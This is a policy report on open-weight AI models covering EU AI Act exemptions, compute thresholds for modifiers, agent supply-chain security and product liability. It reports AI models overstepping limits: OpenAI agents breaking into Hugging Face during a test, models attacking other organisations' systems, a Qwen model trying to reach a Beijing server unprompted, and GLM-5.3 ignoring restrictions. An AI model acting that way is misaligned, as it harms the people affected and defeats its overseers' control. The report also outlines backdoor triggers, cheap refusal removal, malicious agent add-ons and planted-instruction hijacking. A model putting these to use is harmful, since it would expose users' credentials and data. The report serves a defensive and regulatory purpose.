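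According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the authorities can ask for documentation of the model's design, training, data and energy use, and builders receive documentation that explains what the model is for, how to connect it to their own software, and where its training data came from.

The European Commission says the open-source exemption exists because open models help research and the economy, and because a developer that publishes the weights, the model's design and instructions for using it has already been fairly transparent. But the weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the copyright policy and the data summary remain compulsory. The policy must include a way to identify and respect copyright owners' decisions to reserve their works from this kind of use.

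The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its abilities or impact are comparable. Providers of such models lose the exemption because openness about a model does not reduce what people can do with it. For example, a published description of GLM-5.3 does not stop someone from using the model to write an exploit.

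A provider whose model passed 10²⁵ operations can contest the systemic-risk classification by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time, so this argument has a moving baseline, as comparisons of marginal risk do. A provider cannot avoid the classification by arguing that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission considers safeguards a way to manage systemic risk. This rule suits open-weight models, since other people can remove their safeguards.

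Once a model has systemic risk, its provider must keep assessing and reducing the risk for as long as the model exists. The Commission regards everything the provider does after the first large training run as work on the same model. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so on this reading Z.ai would have one continuing set of duties for both. Z.ai could still do little about copies people had already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these rules, takes this difficulty into account. For open-weight models, the Code puts more weight on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model.

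### Which licences count as free and open-source

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. It may require credit, or require people to pass the model on under comparable terms. The European Commission lists several conditions that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to research or other non-commercial use;
- a ban on redistributing the model;
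- a duty to get another licence above a certain number of users;
- a duty to buy a separate licence for particular commercial uses.

The Commission makes an exception for terms that prohibit uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and objective, and must not unfairly target particular groups of users.

GLM-5.3-Flash clearly meets this condition because it uses the MIT licence. The Llama 4 licence fails because its 700-million-user clause is almost exactly the Commission's example of a disqualifying term. Some of Meta's bans on particular uses might be acceptable as safety terms, but the user clause still disqualifies the licence. Kimi K3's licence also appears to fail, since it requires larger companies that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot AI.

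The security review that Z.ai requires of the largest companies selling access to GLM-5.3 is a harder case because Z.ai could call it a safety term. It still probably fails the test, because the Commission's exception concerns dangerous uses, while this clause applies to companies based on their business and size and lets Z.ai decide what they must do to pass. Neither the Commission nor a court has ruled on it.

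A developer must also not make money from access to the model. It may sell optional support or a premium version, but it may not charge businesses for the model while giving it free to universities. The European Commission treats requiring users' personal data like requiring payment, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. This could affect Apertus, the Swiss model whose download page records each person's agreement to a use policy. The Commission accepts reasonable identity checks for safety, so whether Apertus meets this condition would depend on what data its developers collect and how they use it.

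A model can pass the Commission's test without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, because the Commission does not require training code or a detailed description of the data. A provider whose model fails the test can still offer it in the EU, but must prepare the two sets of documents and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative.

Meta would probably count as the provider of Llama 4 in the EU, even though it withheld the rights to the model from people and companies based there. The European Commission says that if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, including products intended for it, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider. Meta's exclusion is narrower, because it lets companies based elsewhere sell products containing Llama 4 to European customers. Like other developers that supplied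 models in the EU before August 2025, Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply for those models.

### When a downstream builder becomes a provider

Under the Act, changing a model can turn it into a new one, but the Act sets no threshold for when this happens. The European Commission decided that someone who modifies a model should become a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

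A common estimate of training computing is six operations for each weight and each token of text. For a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

1. Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
2. The line for a modifier: a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations.
3. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens: 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

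The fine-tuning uses 1/5,000 of the computing needed to reach the threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider. To reach that threshold, the builder would have to train the model on about 5 trillion tokens.

Some developers do not publish how much computing they used. If a builder cannot find out or estimate the figure, the European Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it does not. The lower threshold would be much stricter than the true one for the 70-billion-weight model, but fine-tuning that model on a billion tokens would still use only about an eightieth of the computing needed to reach it.

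Removing safeguards normally takes less computing than a third of the original training, the threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. If each example had 1,000 tokens, this would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ operations on the 70-billion-weight model, 500 million times less than the threshold. Even the longest attack in the Deep Ignorance experiment used hundreds of times less computing than the threshold.

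A company that removes a model's refusals and publishes the modified copy therefore does not normally become the model's provider, so it does not have to document the change, assess the danger or notify the Commission. The same would apply to Abliteration, the company that runs a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals. However, if Abliteration offered its service in the EU, it could have duties as the provider of an AI system.

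Commercial adaptation of an open model can exceed the Commission's computing limit. Cursor says its own training for Composer 2 used about three times as much computing as the original training of Kimi K2.5, or about nine times the limit. If Cursor supplies Composer 2 in the EU, it is probably a model provider there.

A builder in that position has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the new one does too, and the builder takes on all the resulting duties. When the European Commission applies the 10²⁵ threshold, it also adds the computing used to train the original model to the computing the builder used. A heavily retrained model could therefore have systemic risk even if neither the original training nor the retraining would have passed the threshold alone.

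### Why the Commission counts computing

The Commission wanted a test that small companies could apply themselves, and the amount of computing used to modify a model is fairly easy to estimate. That amount rises with both the size of the model and the amount of training text. Setting the threshold as a fraction of the computing used to train the original model treats small and large models alike, because the same fine-tuning takes more computing on a larger model. A modification big enough to exceed the threshold has also probably used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright.

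For models with systemic risk, the European Commission also argues that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, so the modifier should assess it. This suggests that the original developer remains responsible for considering changes it can foresee. People remove refusals so often and so cheaply that any developer of an open-weight model should expect it, so the rule is less lenient than it looks for models with systemic risk. For other models, the Act's model rules require neither the developer nor the modifier to consider what happens after the safeguards are removed.

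The main objection to the one-third rule follows from a report by Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, though the report does not discuss the rule itself. They point out that people can bypass safeguards or fine-tune them away with little cost or effort, and that a model's size is no longer a perfect measure of its abilities or risks. The amount of computing used to modify a model is an imperfect measure too. A university that improves a model's Thai may use far more computing than someone who removes every refusal, though the second change is much more dangerous.

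A rule based on how dangerous a modified model is would be harder to apply, because someone would have to test each modified copy. Lowering the compute threshold enough to cover modifications that remove a model's refusals would also turn thousands of harmless fine-tuners into providers. It would do little about anonymous uploaders, because the authorities would first have to find them. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute, and says it may change its approach.

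The European Commission treats the computing power used to modify a model as only an indication of whether the change is significant. It could therefore argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, even if that took little training. But the Commission tells builders in its FAQ that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A company that relied on that answer would have a good defence.

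Other parts of the Act apply regardless of how much computing power was used to modify a model. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content showing people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban applies to anyone who offers such a system, even if fine-tuning it took little computing power. Unlike the new British offence, the ban concerns systems and does not make possessing a model a crime.

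### Putting a model into a high-risk system

A company that stays far below the one-third threshold can still have extensive duties as the provider of a system. These duties are heaviest for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit or controlling medical devices. An open licence does not exempt the provider or deployer of a high-risk system from their duties. The provider must manage the system's risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible and check that it is accurate and secure before selling it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign suitable people to oversee the system.

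The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices, Help Net Security reports. From 2 December 2027, some deployers will also have to assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before using it. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

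WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the postponement did not affect the duties that began in August 2026. Chatbots must now tell people they are talking to a machine, and providers must mark content generated or altered by AI. The marking duty is hard to guarantee with open weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that anyone who runs a model privately can leave out the marks or remove any that its developer has built into the weights, though an honest company can still add them to its own product.

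The open-source exemption leaves more of this work to the builder. The French company in the earlier example will have to explain how its recruitment tool works and show that it performs reliably. If it builds the tool on an exempt model, the model's developer does not have to give it the documents that the developer of a closed model would. The company has to rely on what the developer has published, test the model itself or choose another one.

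If a developer owes those documents and fails to supply them, the builder can complain to the Commission. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a complaint channel that opened in August for companies that build on other people's models. It covers breaches of the model provider's duties, so a builder could report an exempt developer for not publishing a data summary, but not for withholding documents that the exemption makes optional.

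### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission enforces the rules for model providers through its AI Office. It can demand information, test a model, order the provider to reduce the risks or recall the model, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Even a successful recall of an open-weight model would leave downloaded copies in use. National authorities supervise most AI systems. Help Net Security reports that Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year.

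The Commission began by sending formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks.

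Accounts also differ on how many companies received them. Mondaq says that more than 30 got the questions about copyright and data. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about 20 companies got those questions and about 10 more got the safety questions. She said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies that the report does not name.

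Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about incidents in which their models had attacked other organisations' systems. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. That month campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to move beyond information requests to testing, removal from the market and fines.

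Staffing is one obstacle to enforcement. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers took effect. By October the AI Office's safety unit had about 40, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The newsletter also cites a legal difficulty, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face. Political pressure may slow the Commission too. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, describes the Trump administration's growing criticism of the EU's digital rules. She adds that Meta had not signed the voluntary Code of Practice. Meta therefore has to show in some other way that it complies.

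### Chinese developers with no office in the EU

The Act applies to a Chinese developer that supplies a model in the EU, even if it has no office there. If its licence passes the Commission's test and the model has no systemic risk, the developer does not need a European representative. It must still produce the copyright policy and data summary, but the Commission may have nobody in Europe to contact about them.

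A developer of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative whatever the model's licence. Mätzler, whose own company represents model providers in the EU, writes that the first requests showed the AI Office expected developers to have appointed one already. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it, but may struggle to collect from a company with no European assets. A threat to restrict access to the EU market would worry a developer that sells access to its models there much more than one that only gives away weights.

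CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, considers Chinese open models harder for Western regulators to reach than other models. EuroProspects cites a review in which 88 per cent of Chinese open models were available in the EU and 97 per cent had permissive licences, but only 12 per cent disclosed basic information about their training data. These figures, which predate enforcement, suggest that many developers with permissive licences had not prepared for the data duty that still applies to them. They do not show that those developers broke the law, because the Act requires only a summary of the data and gives developers until August 2027 to comply for older models.

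European officials can at least examine these models without the developers' help. In October 2026 the EU's Joint Research Centre was testing Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers, without having negotiated special access or licences, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also testing several, but it depends on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for access to the leading closed models. Officials can learn from the tests how dangerous a Chinese model is, but they cannot use them to make its developer respond to inquiries.

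China's guidance gives the communities that share and alter models a part in preventing misuse, while the EU's model rules concentrate on the provider and leave out most people who modify a model. TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, recommends that developers and open-source communities work together on rules for disclosing risks, prohibited uses and security obligations, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. This recommendation depends on cooperation unless Beijing turns it into law, whereas the Commission can fine a provider. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the Chinese standards body has begun drafting rules for the release and reuse of open models. Beijing has also considered limits on foreign access, which could go further. In May, an expert panel proposed that basic open-source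 tools should only need registration, that advanced technologies should pass a security review, and that developers should keep the most sensitive models private or within China, according to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*.

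## Building an agent from free parts: what the builder must supply

A company that builds a product on an open-weight model takes on security work that the developer of a closed model would have done for it. The work is harder if the product is an agent, a model connected to tools so it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

Suppose a lettings agency with 40 staff wants an agent to handle tenants' emails. It downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on several years of its own correspondence. It connects the model to a free agent program, which passes messages between the model and other software. Finally, it gives the agent the passwords to its mailbox, its tenant database and the account from which it pays repair firms.

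Microsoft and Nvidia published guidance for organisations in this position in October 2026. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) presents it as a shared list of risks, tests and controls. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the two companies say that the difference with open models lies in who provides the controls, and they do not treat openness as dangerous in itself. Nvidia sells chips, so it has little reason to exaggerate the extra work for companies that run their own models, but Microsoft sells security products that do some of that work.

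For the lettings agency, the duties would divide roughly as follows.

| Step | What a closed provider would have supplied | Who must supply it now |
|---|---|---|
| Download the model | A genuine copy, running on the provider's own computers | The developer signs the file, and the agency checks the signature |
| Fine-tune it on the agency's records | Screening and monitoring that still work if the refusals weaken | The agency, which has to retest the model and add its own screening |
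| Connect the agent program and its add-ons | Often an agent program that the provider maintains, but no guarantee for add-ons from elsewhere | The program's maintainers repair its faults, and the agency chooses and checks the add-ons |
| Hand over tools and passwords | Training to resist planted instructions, and some chance of noticing a hijacked agent | The model's developer does the training, and the agency limits what the agent can reach |
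| Keep the agent running | Repairs and new versions for all customers at once | The agency, which has to follow security news and replace the model itself |

With a closed model, the agency would still have had to do some of this itself. The provider could not know, for example, whether an agent that answers emails about broken boilers needs to make payments. But the agency would have had a contract with a supplier that had a security team. Model files released under permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 come without any warranty.

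### Checking where the file came from

The agency must first make sure it has the right file. In spring 2026 a Hugging Face page imitated Privacy Filter, an open-weight OpenAI model that removes personal details from text. Windows users who followed the page's instructions installed a program that stole data from their browsers and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the page topped the site's trending list and showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated that number. Hugging Face then disabled the page.

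That November, researchers at malspark scanned all 3.27 million public models on the site and found five that would infect the computers of people who ran them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the uploaders had advertised all five as "uncensored" and that the models had 2,428 downloads between them. Three targeted coding agents. The scan may have missed other infected models, because a scan finds only the tricks its makers know to look for.

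Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means confirming where a file came from before testing what it does. A developer can sign a file with a secret key, and anyone can then use the matching public key to check that it is the file the developer signed. The check fails if even one weight has changed. When a model has no signature, Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to record its integrity as an open risk, though doing so does not protect the agency any better.

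A valid signature also does not show what the publisher did before signing. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* warns that a model's page may claim the publisher trained it from scratch when it is a modified copy of someone else's. Even honest publishers build on one another's work. *Models Don't Have Passports* notes that some of Nvidia's Nemotron models descend from Alibaba's Qwen, so a buyer who wanted to avoid Chinese models could not rely on the publisher's name.

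### A hidden trigger that ordinary tests miss

Checking the origin comes first because a tampered model can pass every test the agency is likely to run. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October 2026, describes an experiment on a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The security company trained the copy to behave normally until a request contained a particular phrase, and then to take a harmful action.

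ProjectDiscovery tested the altered model on 50 requests that contained the phrase and 50 that did not. The model took the harmful action every time the phrase appeared and the correct, ordinary action every time it did not. When the company connected the model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the phrase made it hand over the passwords and keys stored with a software project. Training this version took about two and a half hours and cost about $8, and the whole experiment cost less than $50. Whoever planted the trigger could also change its effect months later without altering the model again.

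A company that tested the model with ordinary requests would have seen it work perfectly, and it could not test every possible phrase. Schneier (2026) commented in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* that AI systems have all the supply-chain weaknesses of regular software. They are worse in one respect, because an expert can take an ordinary program apart and work out what it does, while a model's behaviour is spread over billions of numbers.

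ProjectDiscovery sells security testing, and it used a small model with no safeguard between the model and the agent to block suspicious actions. Other researchers have had similar results, though. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer in Manchester, spent about an hour and less than $100 making a model write code with a serious security flaw. She found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones. Help Net Security reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting trigger by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's weights.

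These were all demonstrations. The five models that malspark found relied on additions to the file rather than altered weights, and malware scanners have a better chance of catching such additions. Tools for finding triggers in the weights are at an early stage. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for signs of triggers without knowing them in advance. It works best on triggers that always produce the same output and may miss subtler ones, according to Xakep's *В Microsoft создали сканер для обнаружения бэкдоров в LLM* (2026). The scanner also needs the model's files, so a customer cannot use it on a closed model and has to trust the provider. Huang and colleagues tried to remove unknown triggers from agents, with results that Vaughan (2026) calls encouraging but incomplete.

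### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Even if the agency starts with an untampered model, it may damage the safeguards itself. Training the model on the agency's letters about rent and boilers can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, although the letters contain nothing dangerous.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and compared their responses to harmful requests before and after. The share of requests that got a fully harmful answer rose from under 1 per cent to about 16 per cent for a small Llama 2 model, and from under 6 per cent to about 32 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Keeping GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights private did not preserve its refusals, because customers could fine-tune the model through OpenAI's service.

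Those models are long obsolete, but the problem remains. The Deep Ignorance experiment found it again in 2025 in a safeguard added after training, and Microsoft and Nvidia still warn in their guidance that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance. The agency would therefore not notice the weakened protections in daily use, though the agent might write better letters.

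This may not matter much if only the staff use the agent, but if tenants can write to it, one of them might get it to draft threats in the agency's name. The agency can check whether fine-tuning has made the model less likely to refuse by giving it the same harmful requests before and after. The test should also include some harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would pass on the harmful ones but be useless.

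Free tools for this now exist. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and repair methods developed with Microsoft and others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. Someone at the agency would still have to know the tests exist, run them and understand the results.

The records are also a risk because a model may repeat one tenant's details to another. A checklist for companies on the industry site NHIMG includes examining fine-tuning data for sensitive material before using it. The agency would also have to do this before fine-tuning a closed model.

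### Planted instructions and the agent's passwords

An agent that reads emails also reads whatever strangers send. Someone could pose as a plumber, email the agency and include a line telling the agent to forward every tenant's bank details. The model receives both the agency's instructions and the email as text, and it may follow the email's instructions instead of the agency's. NIST, the US standards body that CAISI is part of, calls this agent hijacking.

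In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow malicious instructions that drew them away from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details.

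A ratio can make a failure rate sound higher than it is. If the American models had failed once in a hundred attempts, R1-0528 would have failed 12 times, which is bad but does not mean that it usually obeyed attackers. The announcement was also openly political, with the Commerce Secretary declaring that American AI "dominates". MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* notes that CAISI acknowledged methodological limitations in its measurements. The comparison was also between developers, so it does not show that publishing a model's weights makes it easier to hijack. Resistance depends on training, which the developer of a closed model could neglect too.

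There appears to be no comparable public figure for newer open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the factor of 12 may no longer apply. The nearest broad evidence is about users who try to talk a model out of its refusals. Cisco tested eight open-weight models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, and found that attacks spread over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as single requests. Those models also date from 2025 or earlier. More recently, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored explicit restrictions, but that test did not include planted instructions.

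A newer model can also do something unwanted even when no one is attacking it. In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model tried to send a short test text to an Alibaba server in Beijing. The attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection.

According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, outside researchers thought Alibaba had probably trained the model in practice environments that stored files on the company's own servers, and that the model had picked up the habit there. Cohere competes with Alibaba, but it published its test records and said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* puts the rate at fewer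 than one in 100,000 actions. At that rate, a lettings agency's agent that took 10,000 actions a week would attempt this at most about once every ten weeks.

The agency can guard against planted instructions, hidden triggers and bad habits alike by limiting what the agent can do. It could let the agent prepare payments for a person to approve, show it only the records of the tenant whose message it is handling, and block connections to unfamiliar servers. A hijacked agent could then do much less damage, but the agency would also save less time, because much of the agent's usefulness comes from acting alone.

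### OpenClaw and its add-ons

Many people have assembled agents at home without any such precautions. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent program that users run on their own computers and control through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Peter Steinberger launched it in 2025 as Clawdbot. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*, he renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic asked for a change, and then OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. More than 141,000 people had bookmarked its code on GitHub by the time of *ClawdPwned*, a study of its add-ons.

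Users often connected OpenClaw, an open agent program, to Claude, a closed model. Using a closed model did not protect them from harmful add-ons. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are folders of instructions and code that teach the agent new tasks, and they have direct access to the user's files. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, the program's public marketplace.

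Koi Security audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about one in eight, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). Nearly all of them told the user to first install another program, which stole passwords from Macs. Claude's refusals did not protect users who installed the malware by hand. CyberDesserts' blog post *OpenClaw Security Risks* (2026) reports that by March the number of known malicious skills had passed 1,184, in a marketplace that had grown to more than 13,700.

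Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester, showed how little users checked what they downloaded. He published a skill with a hidden back door and inflated its popularity, and 16 developers in seven countries downloaded it within eight hours, according to Paubox's *Malicious crypto skills compromise OpenClaw AI assistant users*. He also found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages that anyone on the internet could open without a password. CyberDesserts reports many more exposed installations, 135,000 in February and 63,070 in a separate analysis in March, though these have not necessarily been broken into. The two analyses may have counted different things, so the lower figure does not prove that users had secured their machines.

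The maintainers were slow to act at first. Paul McCarty, who found 386 malicious skills in early February, said he contacted the team several times and that Steinberger replied he had too much to do. OpenClaw then added a way to report skills and began scanning them with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service. It now blocks skills the scan finds malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones and rescans all active skills daily. It also took on O'Reilly as a security consultant, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*.

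Scanning is much better at catching known malware than harmful instructions in plain English, and Steinberger described it as only one layer of defence. The daily checks are sensible because attackers can change a skill after people have begun to trust it. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers were copying legitimate skills and adding code to steal passwords later. One family of these copies had 1.7 million downloads.

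No one seems to have been held responsible for the harm. Researchers traced more than 300 of the malicious skills to a single account, "hightower6eu", but did not publicly identify the person behind it, and they reported no arrest, fine or compensation. The maintainers faced public criticism and improved the marketplace. People who had lost passwords or cryptocurrency apparently had to deal with the losses themselves.

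### What a small builder can and cannot check

Many people in the industry think the builder is the right person to prevent harm. Microsoft's *From capability to responsibility* (2026) says that organisations which deploy advanced models are often the best placed to act after release. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports a similar view from Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, that businesses have to secure the systems they deploy, whether the model is open or closed. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes model developers, objected that draft American guidance concentrated on a model's first developer and gave too little attention to everyone else involved. Model developers have an obvious interest in sharing the work, though the argument may still be right.

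The lettings agency knows things that Alibaba or Z.ai cannot know, such as which payments are normal and which tenants have complained. It also holds the passwords. ProjectDiscovery's altered model could steal credentials only because the agent had access to them and could send them out. A company that had withheld the credentials would have been safe from the theft, even without discovering the trigger.

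But limiting an agent's access does not help when its work is itself harmful. Paxton-Fear's model needed no passwords to write code with a security flaw. A firm with experienced programmers might catch the flaw in review, but a small firm that uses an agent because it has no programmers would probably publish the code.

Small builders also cannot inspect much of what they receive. F5 Labs, a security research group quoted by Help Net Security, points out that developers do not guarantee that nobody tampered with a model's training. The agency could not check this itself without the training data.

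The online bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90 per cent when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, Cybernews reports. It can spend some of the savings on security staff. The lettings agency needs much of the same expertise but would save far less. It could rent an open-weight model from a hosting company rather than run one itself, and some hosts check for malware. Microsoft, for example, scans the best-known models in its catalogue. But the agency would then be sending tenants' records to an outside company, which may be what it wanted to avoid.

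It therefore seems reasonable to expect builders to control what their agents can reach, and to expect developers and hosting sites to establish what the files are. A developer can sign a model once for everyone who downloads it. Without a signature, thousands of small firms would each have to investigate their copy, and most would fail. Hugging Face could require signatures for popular models. If Nvidia completes its expected $12.93 billion purchase of the site, it could require the signatures that its own guidance recommends.

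## Who pays for harm: the EU Product Liability Directive and American law

The people who lost passwords to malicious OpenClaw add-ons apparently got no compensation. To recover such a loss, a person has to find someone legally liable for it, and several people or companies may handle an open-weight model before it causes harm.

Suppose a developer publishes a model free of charge under the MIT licence. A second party fine-tunes it to remove the refusals and publishes the modified copy. A software firm builds a health app on this copy because the original kept declining to discuss medicines. A customer asks the app about two drugs she takes, a question the original model would have told her to take to a pharmacist. She follows the app's advice and ends up in hospital.

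Her likely position depends on who each party is and where she sues.

| Party | EU rules from 9 December 2026 | American state law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: a university or non-profit | Usually no claim | Negligence claim possible but hard to win |
| Developer: a company promoting its paid services | Claim possible, but the company can argue that the defect came later | Negligence claim possible but hard to win; product claim uncertain |
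| Modifier: a hobbyist | Usually no claim | Negligence claim possible, if she can find the person |
| Modifier: a business selling access | Probably liable as a manufacturer | Negligence, perhaps product liability |
| The firm that sells the app | Liable if the app or the model inside it is defective | Negligence, perhaps product liability |

### When free software is outside the EU rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Under the new rules, a customer has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was at fault. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on her phone or on a remote server.

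The Directive does not mention weights. It covers AI systems but not "information" or the "mere source code of software", so a developer might argue that weights, being a file of numbers, are only information. That argument would give little protection to the firm selling the app, because the app is plainly software and a component of a product can be any intangible item.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that its developer made or supplied outside a commercial activity. It can still cover software given away at no charge, because a company can supply a product commercially without asking for payment. According to the preamble, uploading software to an open repository does not normally count as putting it on the market, and supply by non-profits is in principle non-commercial. Asking for personal data normally counts as charging, as it does under the AI Act.

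A university that publishes a model for research should therefore qualify for the exemption. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service has a weaker claim, though the Directive does not directly address that business model. The exemption also depends on the licence, and Llama 4's probably fails here too. The preamble describes software whose source code is open, so a developer that publishes weights but no training code may also have trouble qualifying.

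If the developer is a company outside the EU, the customer can also claim against the product's importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act requires some developers to appoint a representative, whom she may then be able to sue, but it exempts many open-source developers.

### What a modification does to liability

The developer's best defence is that the model was not defective when released. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably arose later, and in this case someone else removed the model's refusals after release.

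An open licence could weaken this defence, which does not cover substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control. "Control" includes authorising or consenting to a modification by someone else, and the MIT licence lets anyone modify the model. If a court read that permission as consent, the developer could be liable for a modified copy it had never seen.

A developer would reply that giving everyone permission is not control in any ordinary sense. The preamble lends this some support, since a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of other products merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. But permitting something in writing goes further than failing to prohibit it. Meta would have a stronger argument here, because Llama 4's licence forbids people to remove safety measures. No court has decided the question under the new rules, which do not yet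 apply.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes its manufacturer. Product safety rules may define what is substantial. Where they set no threshold, the change must meet two conditions:

- it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee;
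- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Neither condition depends on computing power, unlike the AI Act's one-third rule for modifiers. A few minutes of fine-tuning could be enough. Removing refusals from a model that discusses medicines clearly increases the risk.

The first condition is less clearly met. A developer that tests its model as OpenAI tested gpt-oss has foreseen this change, so the modifier could argue that the change was not substantial. It would be odd if the developer's careful testing protected the person who removed the model's safeguards. A court could avoid that result by treating the modifier as a manufacturer on other grounds, since the term also covers anyone who develops a product or puts their own name on it.

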